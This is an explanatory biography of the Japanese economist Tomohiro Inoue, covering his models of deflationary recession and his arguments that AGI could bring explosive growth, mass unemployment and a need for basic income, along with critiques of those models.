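# Tomohiro Inoue: his career and his work on the macroeconomics of AI

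## From computing at Keio to economics at Komazawa

Tomohiro Inoue (井上智洋) is a Japanese macroeconomist at Komazawa University in Tokyo. He studies how artificial intelligence could affect the economy as a whole, including growth, employment and prices. Since 2016 he has argued that AI could take over much of the work people now do, that very fast growth and mass unemployment could occur together, and that Japan should pay everyone a basic income.

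That is a minority position in his own profession. Inoue (2025) acknowledged in *なぜ AI 時代にディレクションワークが爆発的に増大するか？* that many economists reject the idea that AI will cause serious unemployment, because the job losses from earlier machines were local and temporary. The title asks why "direction work", his name for telling AI what to make, will grow explosively. His career matters to the Japanese debate because he came to it with training in both computing and economics. He studied computing and worked in the IT industry, then took a doctorate in economics and specialised in growth and money. His warnings therefore come with a formal economic argument, which a reader can test separately from his guesses about when the technology will arrive.

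### Study and posts

Inoue was born in Tokyo and graduated in 1997 from Keio University's Faculty of Environment and Information Studies, according to his profile on the website of MLIT, the Japanese ministry for land, infrastructure and transport. In a 2018 talk to AI researchers, *人工知能は未来の経済をどう変えるか？* ("How will AI change the economy of the future?"), he said his university subject was computer science.

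He then worked at an IT company before entering Waseda University's graduate school of economics, where he received a doctorate in 2011. The MLIT profile doesn't include the company's name or the date he entered Waseda, so it is unclear how much of the fourteen years between the two degrees he spent in industry. A Japanese master's and doctorate normally take five years together, which would put his return to university in about 2006 at the latest, though it may well have been earlier.

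He was an assistant professor in Waseda's School of Political Science and Economics for three years from 2012. In 2015 he joined Komazawa's economics faculty as a lecturer and co-founded a study group on AI and society. He became an associate professor at Komazawa in April 2017.

The profile printed with his 2025 article still lists him as an associate professor and adds a second post, senior researcher at the research institute of Keio's Shonan Fujisawa Campus (SFC), where his old faculty is based. The start date of that post is uncertain, but it was probably after April 2021. The Keio magazine that published *Why Basic Income Is Essential in the AI Era* (Inoue, 2021) identified him only as a Komazawa associate professor and Keio alumnus, and it would likely have mentioned a current Keio post.

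Inoue's more recent slides for Japan's communications ministry, *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方* ("Work in the future society of 2050"), cite work from 2026. They list him as a teacher in Komazawa's economics faculty, without giving his rank.

His list of publications includes one programming book, *新しい Javaの教科書* ("The New Java Textbook"), an introduction to Java. The MLIT profile gives no year for it either. He may have written it while at the company or later as a graduate student, so it is evidence that he knew programming well enough to teach it, but not much evidence about his job. SoftBank Creative published the book and later, under the shorter name SB Creative, published his book on AI unemployment.

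Inoue almost certainly supplied the text of these profiles himself. The MLIT version and the 2025 version both include, in nearly the same words, the remark that "recently" he often discusses the effects of AI on the economy, although the 2025 version comes nine years after his first book on the subject. Such a text is good evidence for posts, dates and titles, which a university or a publisher could easily contradict, but much weaker evidence for his motives. None of the profiles gives a reason for leaving the IT industry or for choosing economics. The order of events hardly favours the idea that he foresaw as a programmer what software would do to employment and went to study it, because he specialised in growth and monetary theory first, and his first AI book appeared five years after the doctorate.

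A profile also can't establish how much influence Inoue has had. The MLIT page lists television programmes and mentions his inclusion in *Nikkei Business* magazine's hundred people "creating the next era" for 2017. These suggest that editors and producers wanted to hear from him, but they don't show whether he changed the minds of other economists or officials.

In the 2025 profile, written for an advertising journal, he lists his current posts and then his Waseda doctorate, and leaves out his Keio degree and the IT company. In the two slide decks, one for AI researchers and one for a ministry that oversees telecommunications, he puts his computing background first, then adds that he discusses AI as an economist.

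### The books

The two profiles together list eleven books on economics and society, two of them co-written. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of the Economy* dates from 2016, according to Inoue's ministry slides, and *AI Unemployment* followed in 2023. The profiles give only titles and publishers for the rest. The MLIT profile lists the basic income book as his newest at the time, so the five titles below it in the table are most likely later.

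| Book | Publisher | On the MLIT list | On the 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| *人工知能と経済の未来* (Artificial Intelligence and the Future of the Economy), 2016 | Bungei Shunju | yes | yes |
| *ヘリコプターマネー* (Helicopter Money) | Nikkei | yes | no |
| *人工超知能* (Artificial Superintelligence) | Shuwa System | yes | no |
| *人工知能は資本主義を終焉させるか* (Will Artificial Intelligence End Capitalism?), co-author | PHP | yes | no |
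| *人口減少社会の未来学* (The Future of a Society with a Shrinking Population), co-author | Bungei Shunju | yes | no |
| *AI時代の新・ベーシックインカム論* (A New Theory of Basic Income for the AI Era) | Kobunsha | yes | yes |
| *純粋機械化経済* (The Purely Mechanised Economy) | Nikkei | no | yes |
| *MMT* | Kodansha | no | yes |
| *「現金給付」の経済学* (The Economics of "Cash Payments") | NHK | no | yes |
| *メタバースと経済の未来* (The Metaverse and the Future of the Economy) | Bungei Shunju | no | yes |
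| *AI失業* (AI Unemployment), 2023 | SB Creative | no | yes |

Six of the eleven are about AI. Three are about money and who receives it, including "helicopter money" and modern monetary theory (MMT). Helicopter money is newly created money that the state hands out to the public. MMT is the view that inflation, rather than a lack of funds, is the real limit on a government that issues its own currency. So Inoue kept publishing on monetary economics after he took up AI, and basic income connects the two subjects.

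### The ideas behind the titles

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of tasks, as people can. Specialised AI can do only one kind of task, such as playing shogi (Japanese chess). Inoue's definition of AGI has changed over the years. In the 2018 talk he defined it as AI that can use its intelligence in varied situations as a human being does, and he added that all existing AI was still specialised. By 2025 he defined it more practically, as AI that can do most tasks possible on a computer at least as well as the average specialist in each task. This definition excludes physical work such as painting a wall or watering a plant. He calls a machine that can do such work a "general-purpose robot" and expects it to come later.

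Inoue defended the 2025 test by distinguishing the breadth of intelligence from its height. Some researchers emphasize height, reserving the term AGI for a system that can make Nobel-level discoveries. Inoue cares about breadth, or how many tasks a system can handle. He still requires the system to perform as well as the average specialist, because employers have no use for a program that does many jobs badly.

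The ministry slides define AGI slightly differently, as AI that can do most of the work an average worker can do on a personal computer. Read literally, this later wording sets an easier test, because the AI only has to match what one ordinary employee could do, whereas the 2025 wording requires it to match the average accountant at accounts and the average translator at translation. Inoue may have meant nothing by the change, but a forecast for AGI under one definition doesn't necessarily apply under the other.

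Technological unemployment is unemployment caused by new technology. Inoue's usual example is the bank clerk who loses a job when the bank installs cash machines. In the 2018 talk, he distinguished several levels at which this can happen: an occupation may disappear or employ fewer people, an industry may shrink, or employment may fall across the country. Most of the public argument is about which occupations will disappear, but Inoue considers that the wrong thing to count, since an occupation can survive and still lose most of its workers.

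Higher productivity does not always reduce employment, and the ministry slides explain why through the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose a new machine lets each worker make twice as many shirts, and the price of a shirt falls by half. If people then buy more than twice as many shirts, the industry needs more workers. If they buy only a few more, because they already own enough, it needs fewer. Inoue expects producers of luxuries to need more workers and producers of necessities to need fewer.

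Workers who lose out can also change jobs. In Inoue's account, people moved from farms to factories and then to services, as machines raised output in each sector and customers there eventually had all they wanted. He accepts that technology has not caused a long-run rise in unemployment in the past, and that it is a fallacy to treat the amount of work in the world as fixed. But he replies that technology can still cause unemployment in the meantime, and that even a temporary spell can leave people poor. He argues that workers were able to move between jobs because human intelligence is general and the machines were not. AGI would remove that advantage, because it could already be doing the job a displaced worker hoped to move to.

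Basic income is an unconditional cash payment from the state to every individual, rather than every household, with the same amount going to rich and poor. Inoue usually uses 70,000 yen a month as his example, and he has described the scheme as a child allowance plus an adult allowance. In the Keio magazine he contrasted it with Japan's existing public assistance system, in which officials must decide who deserves help. He thinks this becomes unworkable once very large numbers of people qualify.

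Growth theory is the part of macroeconomics in which economists try to explain why output per person rises over decades. The usual starting point, which Inoue set out for the AI researchers in 2018, is a formula for what an economy can produce:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and so on), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much capital matters relative to labour. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function. If capital and labour both double, so does output. In Inoue's example, two machines and five workers make three cars, so four machines and ten workers make six.

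With α at one third, a common textbook value, doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only about 26 percent, and the economy has to double its capital again to get the next 26 percent. Existing machines also wear out. At some point all of a country's investment goes into replacing them, and growth from accumulating capital stops. After that, only better technology can keep raising output per person.

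In what economists call a steady state, capital and output grow at the same constant rate. Inoue told his audience that this rate roughly equals the rate of technological progress, g. In the formula as written, with a constant number of workers, steady-state growth is g/(1−α), because better technology also produces the extra output from which people build more machines. If α is one third, that is 1.5 times g. The two rates are equal only if A multiplies labour alone, another common way to write the model. Either way, human labour limits growth, because capital can accumulate quickly but each new machine adds less when there are no new workers to run it.

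All of this concerns what an economy can produce, and in the simple model somebody always buys it. Effective demand is what households, firms and government actually spend. If a country could produce goods worth 100 but people spend only 95, firms will cut production and some workers will lose their jobs, however good the technology is. Economists call the missing 5 the output gap. John Maynard Keynes put this problem at the centre of macroeconomics in the 1930s, and it has a long history in Japan, where prices stagnated or fell for much of the time Inoue was training.

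Inoue had studied weak demand as an academic economist before he wrote about AI, and he sees it as a second way that AI could cause unemployment. In his summary of the 2016 book for the ministry, he listed explosive growth as a possibility, but also a severe deflationary slump if demand failed to keep up with what AI could supply. Inoue (2025) returned to the point in a technical report on AGI and robots, recommending that Japan invest national funds in AGI development and consider basic income and measures to stimulate demand.

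## Early models of growth, money and weak demand

Before he took up AI, Inoue's main academic argument, made with Japan in mind, was that weak demand can hold an economy back for decades, so economists are wrong to use separate models for recessions and growth. Economists usually treat weak demand as a short-run problem. They expect prices and wages to fall eventually and spending to recover, after which output depends only on capital, labour and technology.

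He did most of this work with Eiji Tsuzuki and Shunsuke Shinagawa, who were also at Waseda. Each is the first author of at least one of the joint papers, so the ideas are not Inoue's alone, but he was the principal investigator on both research grants that later supported the work.

### Why falling prices may not restore full employment

In the nineteenth century, Thomas Malthus argued that labour-saving inventions raise supply without raising demand, so goods go unsold and people lose their jobs. Later economists answered with the Pigou effect. If prices fall by 2 percent, a household with a million yen in the bank can buy 2 percent more with it, so it spends more. Prices keep falling until people buy everything the economy can produce.

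Inoue and Tsuzuki (2008), in *Technological Unemployment, the Pigou Effect, and Monetary Growth*, accepted that this would work after a single invention. But technology improves every year, so the level that spending must reach may keep rising. They wrote the paper as graduate students to check whether spending ever catches up.

Inoue and Tsuzuki accepted almost every assumption their opponents could want. People in the model foresee the future perfectly, and firms can freely swap machines for workers. The model also leaves out debt deflation, in which falling prices make debts harder to repay and so reduce spending, although Michał Kalecki had used it against the Pigou effect in 1944. Post-Keynesian economists had already argued that unemployment can last, but they did so by rejecting such standard assumptions, and Inoue and Tsuzuki thought the mainstream had often ignored them for that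 reason. The only imperfection that matters in Inoue and Tsuzuki's model is that wages adjust slowly.

Households in the model like to hold money as well as to consume, and in the long run their spending is proportional to their real money balances (money divided by the price level). If potential output grows at the rate of technological change, g, spending can keep pace only if real balances also grow at g. Real balances grow at the rate of money growth, m, minus inflation, π. In the long run, therefore,

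π = m − g

If the central bank creates no new money and technology improves by 2 percent a year, prices have to fall by 2 percent a year. But firms cut prices only as wages fall, and wages fall only while there is unemployment. Inoue and Tsuzuki assumed that wages change at the rate γ(e − 1), where e is employment as a fraction of full employment and γ is the speed of adjustment. Wages and prices must fall together in the long run, which gives

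e = 1 + (m − g)/γ

Suppose γ is 0.5, so that each percentage point of unemployment lowers wages by half a percent a year. With g at 2 percent and no money growth, e is 0.96, and employment stays 4 percent below its full level permanently. The Pigou effect operates the whole time, but only because unemployment keeps wages falling. If everyone found a job, wages would stop falling, real balances would stop growing, and potential output would again grow faster than spending.

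The shortfall disappears if money grows as fast as technology, or if wages adjust instantly (an infinite γ). If money grows faster than technology, prices rise and employment exceeds its normal full level. The labels for underemployment and excess employment are swapped in one of the paper's propositions, but the formula and the abstract are correct on this point.

Inoue and Tsuzuki concluded that the central bank should keep money growth roughly equal to technological change over the long term. They noted that this resembled Milton Friedman's rule of expanding the money supply at a fixed percentage, but Friedman wanted to prevent deflation, and they wanted to prevent unemployment as well. They also had no objection to discretion from year to year. They thought technological unemployment was always a danger, though growth in the money supply usually hides it. In a footnote they named Japan's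 "Heisei recession", the slump that followed the boom of the 1980s, as an actual example.

The formula also breaks down if g is larger than γ + m, because employment would then have to be negative. Inoue and Tsuzuki described such an economy as unstable and excluded the case. In the example above, it would take technological progress of more than 50 percent a year. That must have seemed unrealistic in 2008, but such cases matter for Inoue's later writing on explosive growth.

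A more serious weakness is the definition of the wage as pay per unit of "effective" labour, meaning labour adjusted for technology. If technology improves by 2 percent a year, each worker supplies 2 percent more effective labour each year. In the example, pay per unit falls by 2 percent a year, so pay per worker stays the same. Unemployment only stops workers from getting the 2 percent raise they would get at full employment. That may be realistic, since workers expect a share of rising productivity. But if unemployment acts on pay per worker instead, the same steps give e = 1 + m/γ, and an economy with a constant money supply has full employment however fast its technology improves. The link between technology and unemployment therefore depends on which wage is slow to adjust.

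### Sticky prices and the output gap

The journal version, *A New Keynesian model with technological change* (Inoue and Tsuzuki, 2011), is a three-page article in *Economics Letters*. It has sticky prices and avoids this difficulty. New Keynesian models are the standard tools for studying recessions and monetary policy. They assume that households and firms plan ahead rationally, but that prices or wages are slow to change. Potential output in such a model is what the economy would produce if prices were fully flexible, and a shortage of demand appears as a negative output gap. Inoue and Tsuzuki found that closing the gap requires money to grow at the same rate as technology.

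The argument has three steps:

1. Technology raises potential output at a constant rate g.
2. If money grows more slowly than that, prices must fall every year, for the same reason as in the 2008 paper.
3. Changing a price is costly. Each firm puts off part of its price cut, because a cost next year matters less to it than a cost today. Prices therefore stay slightly too high, and customers buy less than the economy could produce.

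A textbook equation shows roughly how large the gap is. In the New Keynesian Phillips curve, inflation today equals β times expected inflation next year plus κ times the output gap, x. Here β is the weight people put on next year relative to this year, and κ measures how strongly prices respond to the gap. In a steady state inflation is the same every year, so

π = βπ + κx, which means x = (1 − β)π/κ

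With g at 2 percent and no money growth, inflation is −2 percent. If β is 0.96 and κ is 0.1, the output gap is 0.04 × (−2%)/0.1 = −0.8%. Output stays 0.8 percent below potential for as long as money growth stays at zero.

This simplifies the published model but has the right form. In *Is the Long-run Phillips Curve Vertical?*, Inoue, Shinagawa and Tsuzuki worked out in full a closely related model with sticky wages instead of sticky prices. In that model, the employment gap equals a positive constant times ρ(m − g), where ρ is the rate at which households discount the future. The term 1 − β in the textbook equation is approximately ρ. The constant is larger when wage changes are more costly, just as 1/κ is larger when prices are stickier.

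The gap is small because people expect the deflation. In the textbook version, expected deflation next year accounts for 96 percent of this year's price fall, and weak demand has to account for only the other 4 percent. If β is 0.99, which corresponds to the ρ of 0.01 in a numerical illustration by Inoue and colleagues, the gap shrinks to −0.2 percent. A demand shortage can therefore last forever in the model, but with ordinary numbers it is small and hardly enough on its own to explain a lost decade. The 2008 model produced a much bigger shortfall because its wages respond only to current unemployment, not to expected inflation.

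In the 2011 model, the central bank can achieve both stable prices and full output. Tsuzuki and Inoue (2010), in *Policy trade-off in the long run*, had already found that this is possible only when prices are sticky but wages are not. If both are sticky, the central bank has to choose between curbing inflation and closing the gap between actual output and the output that would be best for households. The likely reason is that real wages rise with technology. If prices are stable, money wages must rise by g every year, and if money wages are stable, prices must fall by g every year. When both kinds of change are costly, no rate of money growth avoids both costs.

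### Does money matter in the long run?

The standard objection to this is that money growth has no lasting effect on output or employment, a property economists call superneutrality. If prices have fallen by 2 percent every year for a generation, firms and workers will expect the fall and plan for it, and unemployment will return to a "natural" rate that monetary policy cannot change. The long-run Phillips curve, which plots inflation against unemployment, is then a vertical line.

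Inoue's answer begins with how a model treats the cost of changing prices. If a modeller assumes that any price change is costly, a steady 2 percent deflation is a permanent burden. The same deflation costs nothing, and the long-run output gap vanishes, if only a departure from the usual rate of change is costly. Inoue (2015), in *Macroeconomic Dynamics of Long-run Deflationary Recession*, the final report on his first grant, observed that economists who combine growth and recession models normally make the second assumption. He argued that this is why they learn little new from the combination and can go on treating the short run and the long run separately.

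That is a fair criticism of his colleagues' method, but it also applies to his own, because his result follows just as directly from the first assumption. Which one is better is an empirical question that depends on whether firms and workers still find it costly to make the same change they have made every year for decades.

Inoue and colleagues offered a reason to doubt the evidence for a vertical curve. In their model, employment cannot exceed the whole labour force. Above a certain inflation rate, everyone who can work is working, so more inflation cannot raise employment and the curve is vertical. Below that rate the curve slopes, and lower inflation means higher unemployment. Macroeconomics developed rapidly in the late twentieth century, when inflation in the major economies was fairly high. An economist with data only from such economies would see only the vertical part of the curve.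 They concluded that the natural rate hypothesis is only half true, and that the false half matters most during deflation. The American economist George Akerlof and his co-authors had proposed a similar curve in 1996.

Their explanation may well be correct, but it shows only that economists could have missed the slope. The authors used numbers only to choose between two possible shapes for the curve. They did not estimate the curve or measure how much deflation raises unemployment.

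### From weak demand to slow growth

Inoue submitted his doctoral thesis, 経済成長と有効需要不足 ("Economic Growth and Deficiency of Effective Demand"), in 2011. Its subtitle was "A Dynamic Theory of Long-run Recession". In the models described so far, weak demand lowers the level of output but not its growth rate, because technology improves at the rate g regardless of spending. Japan's problem was also slow growth, and to explain that Inoue needed a model in which demand affects technology. He was already working on this connection by December 2009, when he and Tsuzuki published a paper on it, *Effective Demand Shortage, Endogenous Growth and Monetary Policy* (Inoue and Tsuzuki, 2009), in a Waseda journal. "Endogenous" growth depends on decisions inside the model, such as how much research to do.

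Shinagawa, the first author, and Inoue modeled growth driven by research in *A New Keynesian Model with Endogenous Technological Change*. Some workers make goods and others invent new ones, and the economy grows because the number of goods increases. Wages are sticky, so slow money growth reduces employment, and research falls by a larger proportion than the production of goods. If employment drops below a certain level, no one does research and growth stops. This trap can exist even with a growing money supply if research is unproductive enough. In many cases the economy could settle either in the trap or on a path of steady growth, depending only on people's expectations.

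In this model, the wage is now pay per worker, and the gap closes when money growth is zero rather than when it equals technological change. A negative gap would require the money supply to shrink. Faster money growth still raises growth, but the earlier rule that money must keep up with technology to prevent a demand shortage no longer holds. It does hold in another of Inoue's models, in which the economy becomes more productive through experience of production ("learning by doing"). As he described that model in the 2015 report, money growth equal to economic growth gives zero inflation and normal employment, and slower money growth brings deflation and slower economic growth.

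In 2013, Shinagawa and Inoue added capital and short-lived patents in *Indeterminacy in an R&D-based Endogenous Growth Model with Nominal Wage Stickiness* and again found that faster money growth means faster economic growth. But beyond a certain rate of money growth, many different paths lead to the same long-run state, so changes in expectations alone could make the economy fluctuate, and a government might have to choose between growth and stability.

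They acknowledged that their main result was unusual. Most earlier theorists had found that faster money growth reduces long-run growth, and comparisons across countries often show that higher inflation goes with lower growth. They replied that this pattern is not robust and that some researchers find it only when inflation is extremely high. They limited their claim to economies with low inflation or deflation, such as Japan in the 1990s and 2000s.

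### Japan's lost decades

Some economists blame Japan's long stagnation on weak demand, and others on supply problems such as slow innovation. In *Long-term Monetary Policy and Deflationary Recession*, the final report on his second grant, Inoue (2024) presented his theory as the "missing link" between the two explanations. He argued that weak demand caused a deflationary slump, which led to too little research and so slowed technological progress and growth.

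Inoue's explanation for the drop in research changed over time. His *2020 Fiscal Year Research-status Report* attributes it to a "deflation mindset", in which firms stop investing, hoard their profits and refuse to raise wages because they fear they won't be able to cut them again in the next downturn. He thought this was also one reason why Japan fell behind in information technology and AI. The explanation is plausible, but his formal models support it only indirectly, because in them everyone plans rationally and raising a wage costs as much as cutting it.

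Keiichiro Kobayashi disputed the monetary part of the account. In *なぜデフレーションが続いているのか* ("Why does deflation continue?"), he accepted that a shortage of money explains the long deflation in nineteenth-century Britain, where the gold supply limited the money supply. But a modern central bank can create as much base money (cash and bank reserves) as it likes, so he doubted that Japan had suffered from an unintended shortage. He suggested that the long commitment to zero interest rates had itself led people to expect deflation.

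Inoue gave a partial answer in a model that includes banks. Most of the money people spend is bank deposits, which banks create when they lend. As long as interest rates are positive, deposits grow in line with the reserves that the central bank supplies. At a zero interest rate, deposits shrink slightly however many reserves the banks hold. Inoue called this the "credit creation trap". A country in the trap can be short of money even though its central bank is creating plenty of reserves. Quantitative easing, in which the central bank buys assets with new reserves, has no effect in this model. In the 2024 report, he concluded that government spending could work instead, which contributed to his later support for cash payments.

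The evidence on banks supports part of this. Etsuro Shioji (2015), in *ゼロ金利下における日本の信用創造* ("Credit creation in Japan under zero interest rates"), found almost no sign that Japan's money stock grew in response to the extra base money. But he allowed that the policy may have had some effect on output and prices, which would be hard to reconcile with a model in which it has none.

Later work also gives some support to the link between inflation and research. Miyakawa, Oikawa and Ueda (2022), in *Reallocation effects of monetary policy*, found in Japanese company data that large firms invest more in research and grow faster than small ones when inflation is higher. In their model, as in Inoue's, monetary expansion raises real growth, but the mechanism is different. Inflation forces firms to keep changing their prices, which burdens less innovative firms more, so innovative firms gain market share.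 Their findings make Inoue's conclusion more credible, but they do not show that unemployment or a deflation mindset reduced Japanese research. Inoue offered a theory of how that could happen but did not estimate how much of the stagnation it explains.

Progress on the second grant was slow. Inoue's *2015 Fiscal Year Research-status Report* records that a foreign journal had yet to accept the paper on research and growth, though one eventually did. In a progress report from about 2018, Inoue rated the project behind schedule because people kept asking him for talks, interviews, articles and books about AI and the economy. He hoped to catch up, since the AI boom had died down and he was getting fewer requests. The project was due to finish in March 2020 but ended in March 2023.

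## The turn to AI and the model of an economy without labour

Inoue turned to AI in 2015. That February, two months before he started at Komazawa, he and Koichi Takahashi founded the AI and Society study group, which Inoue's 2018 slides describe as a place to discuss how AI affects society. Takahashi is an AI researcher at RIKEN, a large Japanese research institute. As a student at Keio's Shonan Fujisawa Campus, he developed a simulator of a whole living cell, according to Hitachi's *「人工知能の経済学」視点で考える第4次産業革命* (2016) ("The fourth industrial revolution from the viewpoint of 'the economics of AI'"), a report on an event where both men spoke. He was also deputy head of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a nonprofit whose members hoped to reach AGI by copying the functions of the brain's parts and joining them. Inoue's early date for AGI, around 2030, drew on the Initiative's outlook.

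AGI was also becoming a recognised research subject in Japan. In September 2015 人工知能学会 (2015), the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, announced a research group on AGI, explaining that it had long been thought too difficult but that deep learning had raised expectations. Inoue published the first version of "The Second Great Divergence" in the group's first set of papers. A three-page version followed at the society's 2016 annual conference, and a ten-page one in a science policy journal in 2017. His first readers were therefore mostly AI researchers, who could judge whether AGI was feasible but were less likely than economists to question his assumptions about production.

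### From the steam engine to the AK economy

A general-purpose technology affects every industry and leads to a chain of further inventions. In *The Second Great Divergence*, Inoue gave as examples the steam engine from the first industrial revolution, the internal combustion engine and electric motor from the second, and the computer and internet from the third. He left specialised AI off the list but thought AGI would belong on it, since every industry could use it and it would make possible inventions such as electronic secretaries and general-purpose robots.

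He then asked what an economy needs to produce things. A farming economy needs land and labour. People cannot make more land, and before the industrial revolution they responded to better harvests by having more children, so income per person hardly rose over the long run. Economists call this the Malthusian trap. Machines offered a way out because a factory economy can use part of its output to build more machines, which then produce still more.

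Western countries took this path in the nineteenth century, while much of Asia and Africa stagnated or became poorer under Western exploitation. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz called the split the "great divergence". Inoue borrowed the term and attributed the split mainly to which countries adopted machines. Pomeranz attributed much of it to Britain's coal and the resources of the Americas, which makes the first divergence a less exact precedent for one caused by software.

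The second and third industrial revolutions changed daily life, but production still needed both capital and labour. Inoue called this the Cobb-Douglas economy, after the standard production function. He thought Japan and the United States, growing at 1 or 2 percent a year, had reached the steady state of this economy, while China and India could grow at 7 or 10 percent because they were still accumulating capital.

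If AGI replaced human labour, capital (now including AI) would be the only input left. The French economist Thomas Piketty had called this a "pure robot-economy". Inoue called it an AK economy, after the formula Y = AK, and later a "purely mechanised economy".

### The growth formula

Inoue set out the mathematics in his slides for the communications ministry, using three equations:

Y = AK

K̇ = sY − δK

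Ȧ/A = g

A dot over a variable means its change per year. People save and invest a share s of output, a share δ of the machines wears out each year, and technology improves at the rate g.

Dividing the second equation by K gives the growth rate of capital. Because Y/K equals A, that rate is sA − δ. Output is A times K, so it grows at the sum of their two growth rates, or sA − δ + g. Technology after t years is A₀e^(gt), where A₀ is its starting level, which gives

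growth of output = sA₀e^(gt) − δ + g

Unlike in a Cobb-Douglas economy, output per machine never falls as machines accumulate. Even without technological progress, output would keep growing at sA₀ − δ. With progress, each machine produces more every year, including more machines, so growth accelerates even though g stays the same.

Suppose s is 0.25, A₀ is 0.3, δ is 5 percent and g is 1 percent. With the same g and a capital share of one third, output per person in a Cobb-Douglas economy grows by a constant 1.5 percent a year. The table assumes a constant population and sets initial output to 1 in both economies.

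| Years after the start | AK growth rate | AK output | Cobb-Douglas growth rate | Cobb-Douglas output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% | 1 | 1.5% | 1 |
| 25 | 5.6% | 3.1 | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 50 | 8.4% | 17.6 | 1.5% | 2.1 |

Growth in this example is "explosive" only in the long run, because sA takes about 70 years to double when g is 1 percent. The result also depends heavily on A₀. A value of 0.3 means that machines worth 100 yen produce goods worth 30 yen a year. Capital produces roughly that much today with workers operating it, and machines would have to match that on their own. With A₀ at 0.15, output would at first shrink by a quarter of a percent a year. Firms would be unlikely to dismiss their workers then. According to Hitachi's report of the 2016 event, Inoue said that firms will keep employing people wherever machines cost more.

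The mathematics is not original to Inoue. Aghion, Jones and Jones derived essentially the same formula in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and described it as a well-known case. They called it a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any given time, as distinct from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite by a certain date. Inoue's contribution was to use the formula in an account of economic history and of what might happen to countries like Japan.

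### Would late adopters fall behind for good?

Inoue uses the term "second great divergence" for what happens if some countries switch to the AK economy and others do not. Income per person split into two paths in the first divergence, while his chart of the second shows growth rates splitting, with the late countries staying near 2 percent as the early ones accelerate. In his 2018 talk at the transport ministry, Inoue warned that a country that avoided AI for fear of unemployment would end up stagnating. He expected the United States or China to take off first and thought Japan might be left behind. In his more recent slides for the communications ministry, he goes further and predicts that the rising countries will rule the stagnant ones.

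The formula supports only part of this. Growth in an AK economy depends on the current level of technology, not on how long ago the country switched. In the example above, a country that switched 25 years late with the same technology would immediately grow at 5.6 percent, as fast as the leaders, though the leaders would still be about twice as rich. Growth rates would diverge permanently only if something kept the late country from adopting the technology.

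Inoue later suggested that this was less likely for AGI and more likely for robots. In his 2025 essay on direction work, he argued that people all over the world could use AGI almost as soon as it existed, because it is cheap software. General-purpose robots have to be bought, maintained and supplied with electricity, so he expected small firms and developing countries to adopt them slowly. Aghion and colleagues also suggested that AI could make the most advanced technology easier to imitate. If so, poorer countries might catch up faster.

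### What happens to workers' income

The journal version contains results on jobs and incomes that the 2016 conference paper leaves out. Inoue (2017), in *The Second Great Divergence*, concluded that in an AK economy the employment rate and labour's share of income approach 0 percent, while capital's share approaches 100 percent. The abstract of the first version is the same, so he had reached these conclusions by 2015. In the Cobb-Douglas example, labour receives two thirds of all income. People who own no capital would therefore lose almost all their income, so he proposed a basic income for them.

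Labour's share of income can approach zero without wages doing the same. If a worker can always do the job of a fixed amount of machinery, pay rises with technology, and labour's share shrinks only because the number of machines rises much faster. Pay falls if machines improve relative to people. Employment approaches zero only if people cannot live on, or will not accept, what a machine would cost for the same work. Inoue's conclusion about employment therefore requires, besides perfect substitution, that machines keep getting cheaper relative to people, which is plausible for software.

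### Automated research and robots

In 2018 Inoue still expected people to do research, management and product planning while machines made the products, so technology improved at a constant rate in his model. In *How will artificial general intelligence change the economy?* (2025), Inoue dropped that restriction and argued that automated science would speed up technological progress. Takahashi had made a similar argument at the 2016 event, where he called the idea "AI-driven science" and placed it at the core of the fourth industrial revolution. Inoue probably knew the idea long before he put it at the centre of a paper.

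The change has a large effect on growth in the worked example. If g is 3 percent instead of 1 percent, growth reaches nearly 14 percent after 25 years rather than 5.6 percent. Aghion and colleagues showed that a Type II explosion can occur if machines do all research and each discovery makes the next one easier. But they also pointed out that good ideas may become harder to find, for an AI as well as for people, in which case automated research could still slow down.

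In the 2025 paper, Inoue also separated two stages of job losses. AGI would replace white-collar workers, and general-purpose robots would replace blue-collar workers. This creates a problem for his growth chart in the communications ministry slides, which shows growth rates splitting when AGI appears, around 2030. The slides put general-purpose robots later, in the 2030s. Until the robots arrive, production still needs manual labour, so Y = AK does not yet apply.

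The income results support Inoue's recommendation that Japan invest public money in AGI better than the growth formula does. Japan could adopt foreign AGI and still grow fast, but if nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, much of the gain would go abroad unless people in Japan owned some of that capital. This may have been Inoue's reason, though it isn't in the abstract.

### Weak links

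Inoue openly assumed that AGI would be a perfect substitute for human labour and did not try to show that this would happen. But he wrote that AGI would replace "most" labour, then used an equation with no labour in it. Whether growth explodes may depend on whether AGI replaces most labour or all of it.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, divided production into many tasks in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In each task a machine can fully replace a worker, as in Inoue's model. But the tasks complement one another, so doing one extremely well cannot make up for doing another badly. A restaurant with unlimited free food and one waiter can still serve only as many customers as the waiter can manage. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that limit output in this way weak links.

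They first considered what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share c of all costs, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.3. They assumed that cognitive labour accounts for a third of costs, and the formula then gives a gain of about 19 percent (their draft has 18). That is a one-time gain, from infinitely productive AI in every office job. It is also a rough guide to the period between AGI and general-purpose robots in Inoue's timeline. The estimate is very sensitive to σ, however. At 0.5 the gain is 50 percent, and at 0.75 output more than triples.

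If people must always do 5 percent of the tasks and σ is 0.3, infinite productivity in the other 95 percent makes output about 3.6 times as large. Growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year. In a Cobb-Douglas economy (where σ is 1) with 95 percent of tasks automated and g at 1 percent, steady growth would be 20 percent a year. The dispute is therefore about both how many tasks AI can do and how much output depends on the tasks it cannot do.

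Jones and Tonetti also get an AK economy and explosive growth if machines can do every task. Jones had helped derive the same formula in the earlier paper with Aghion. Jones and Tonetti therefore object to Inoue's starting assumption rather than his mathematics.

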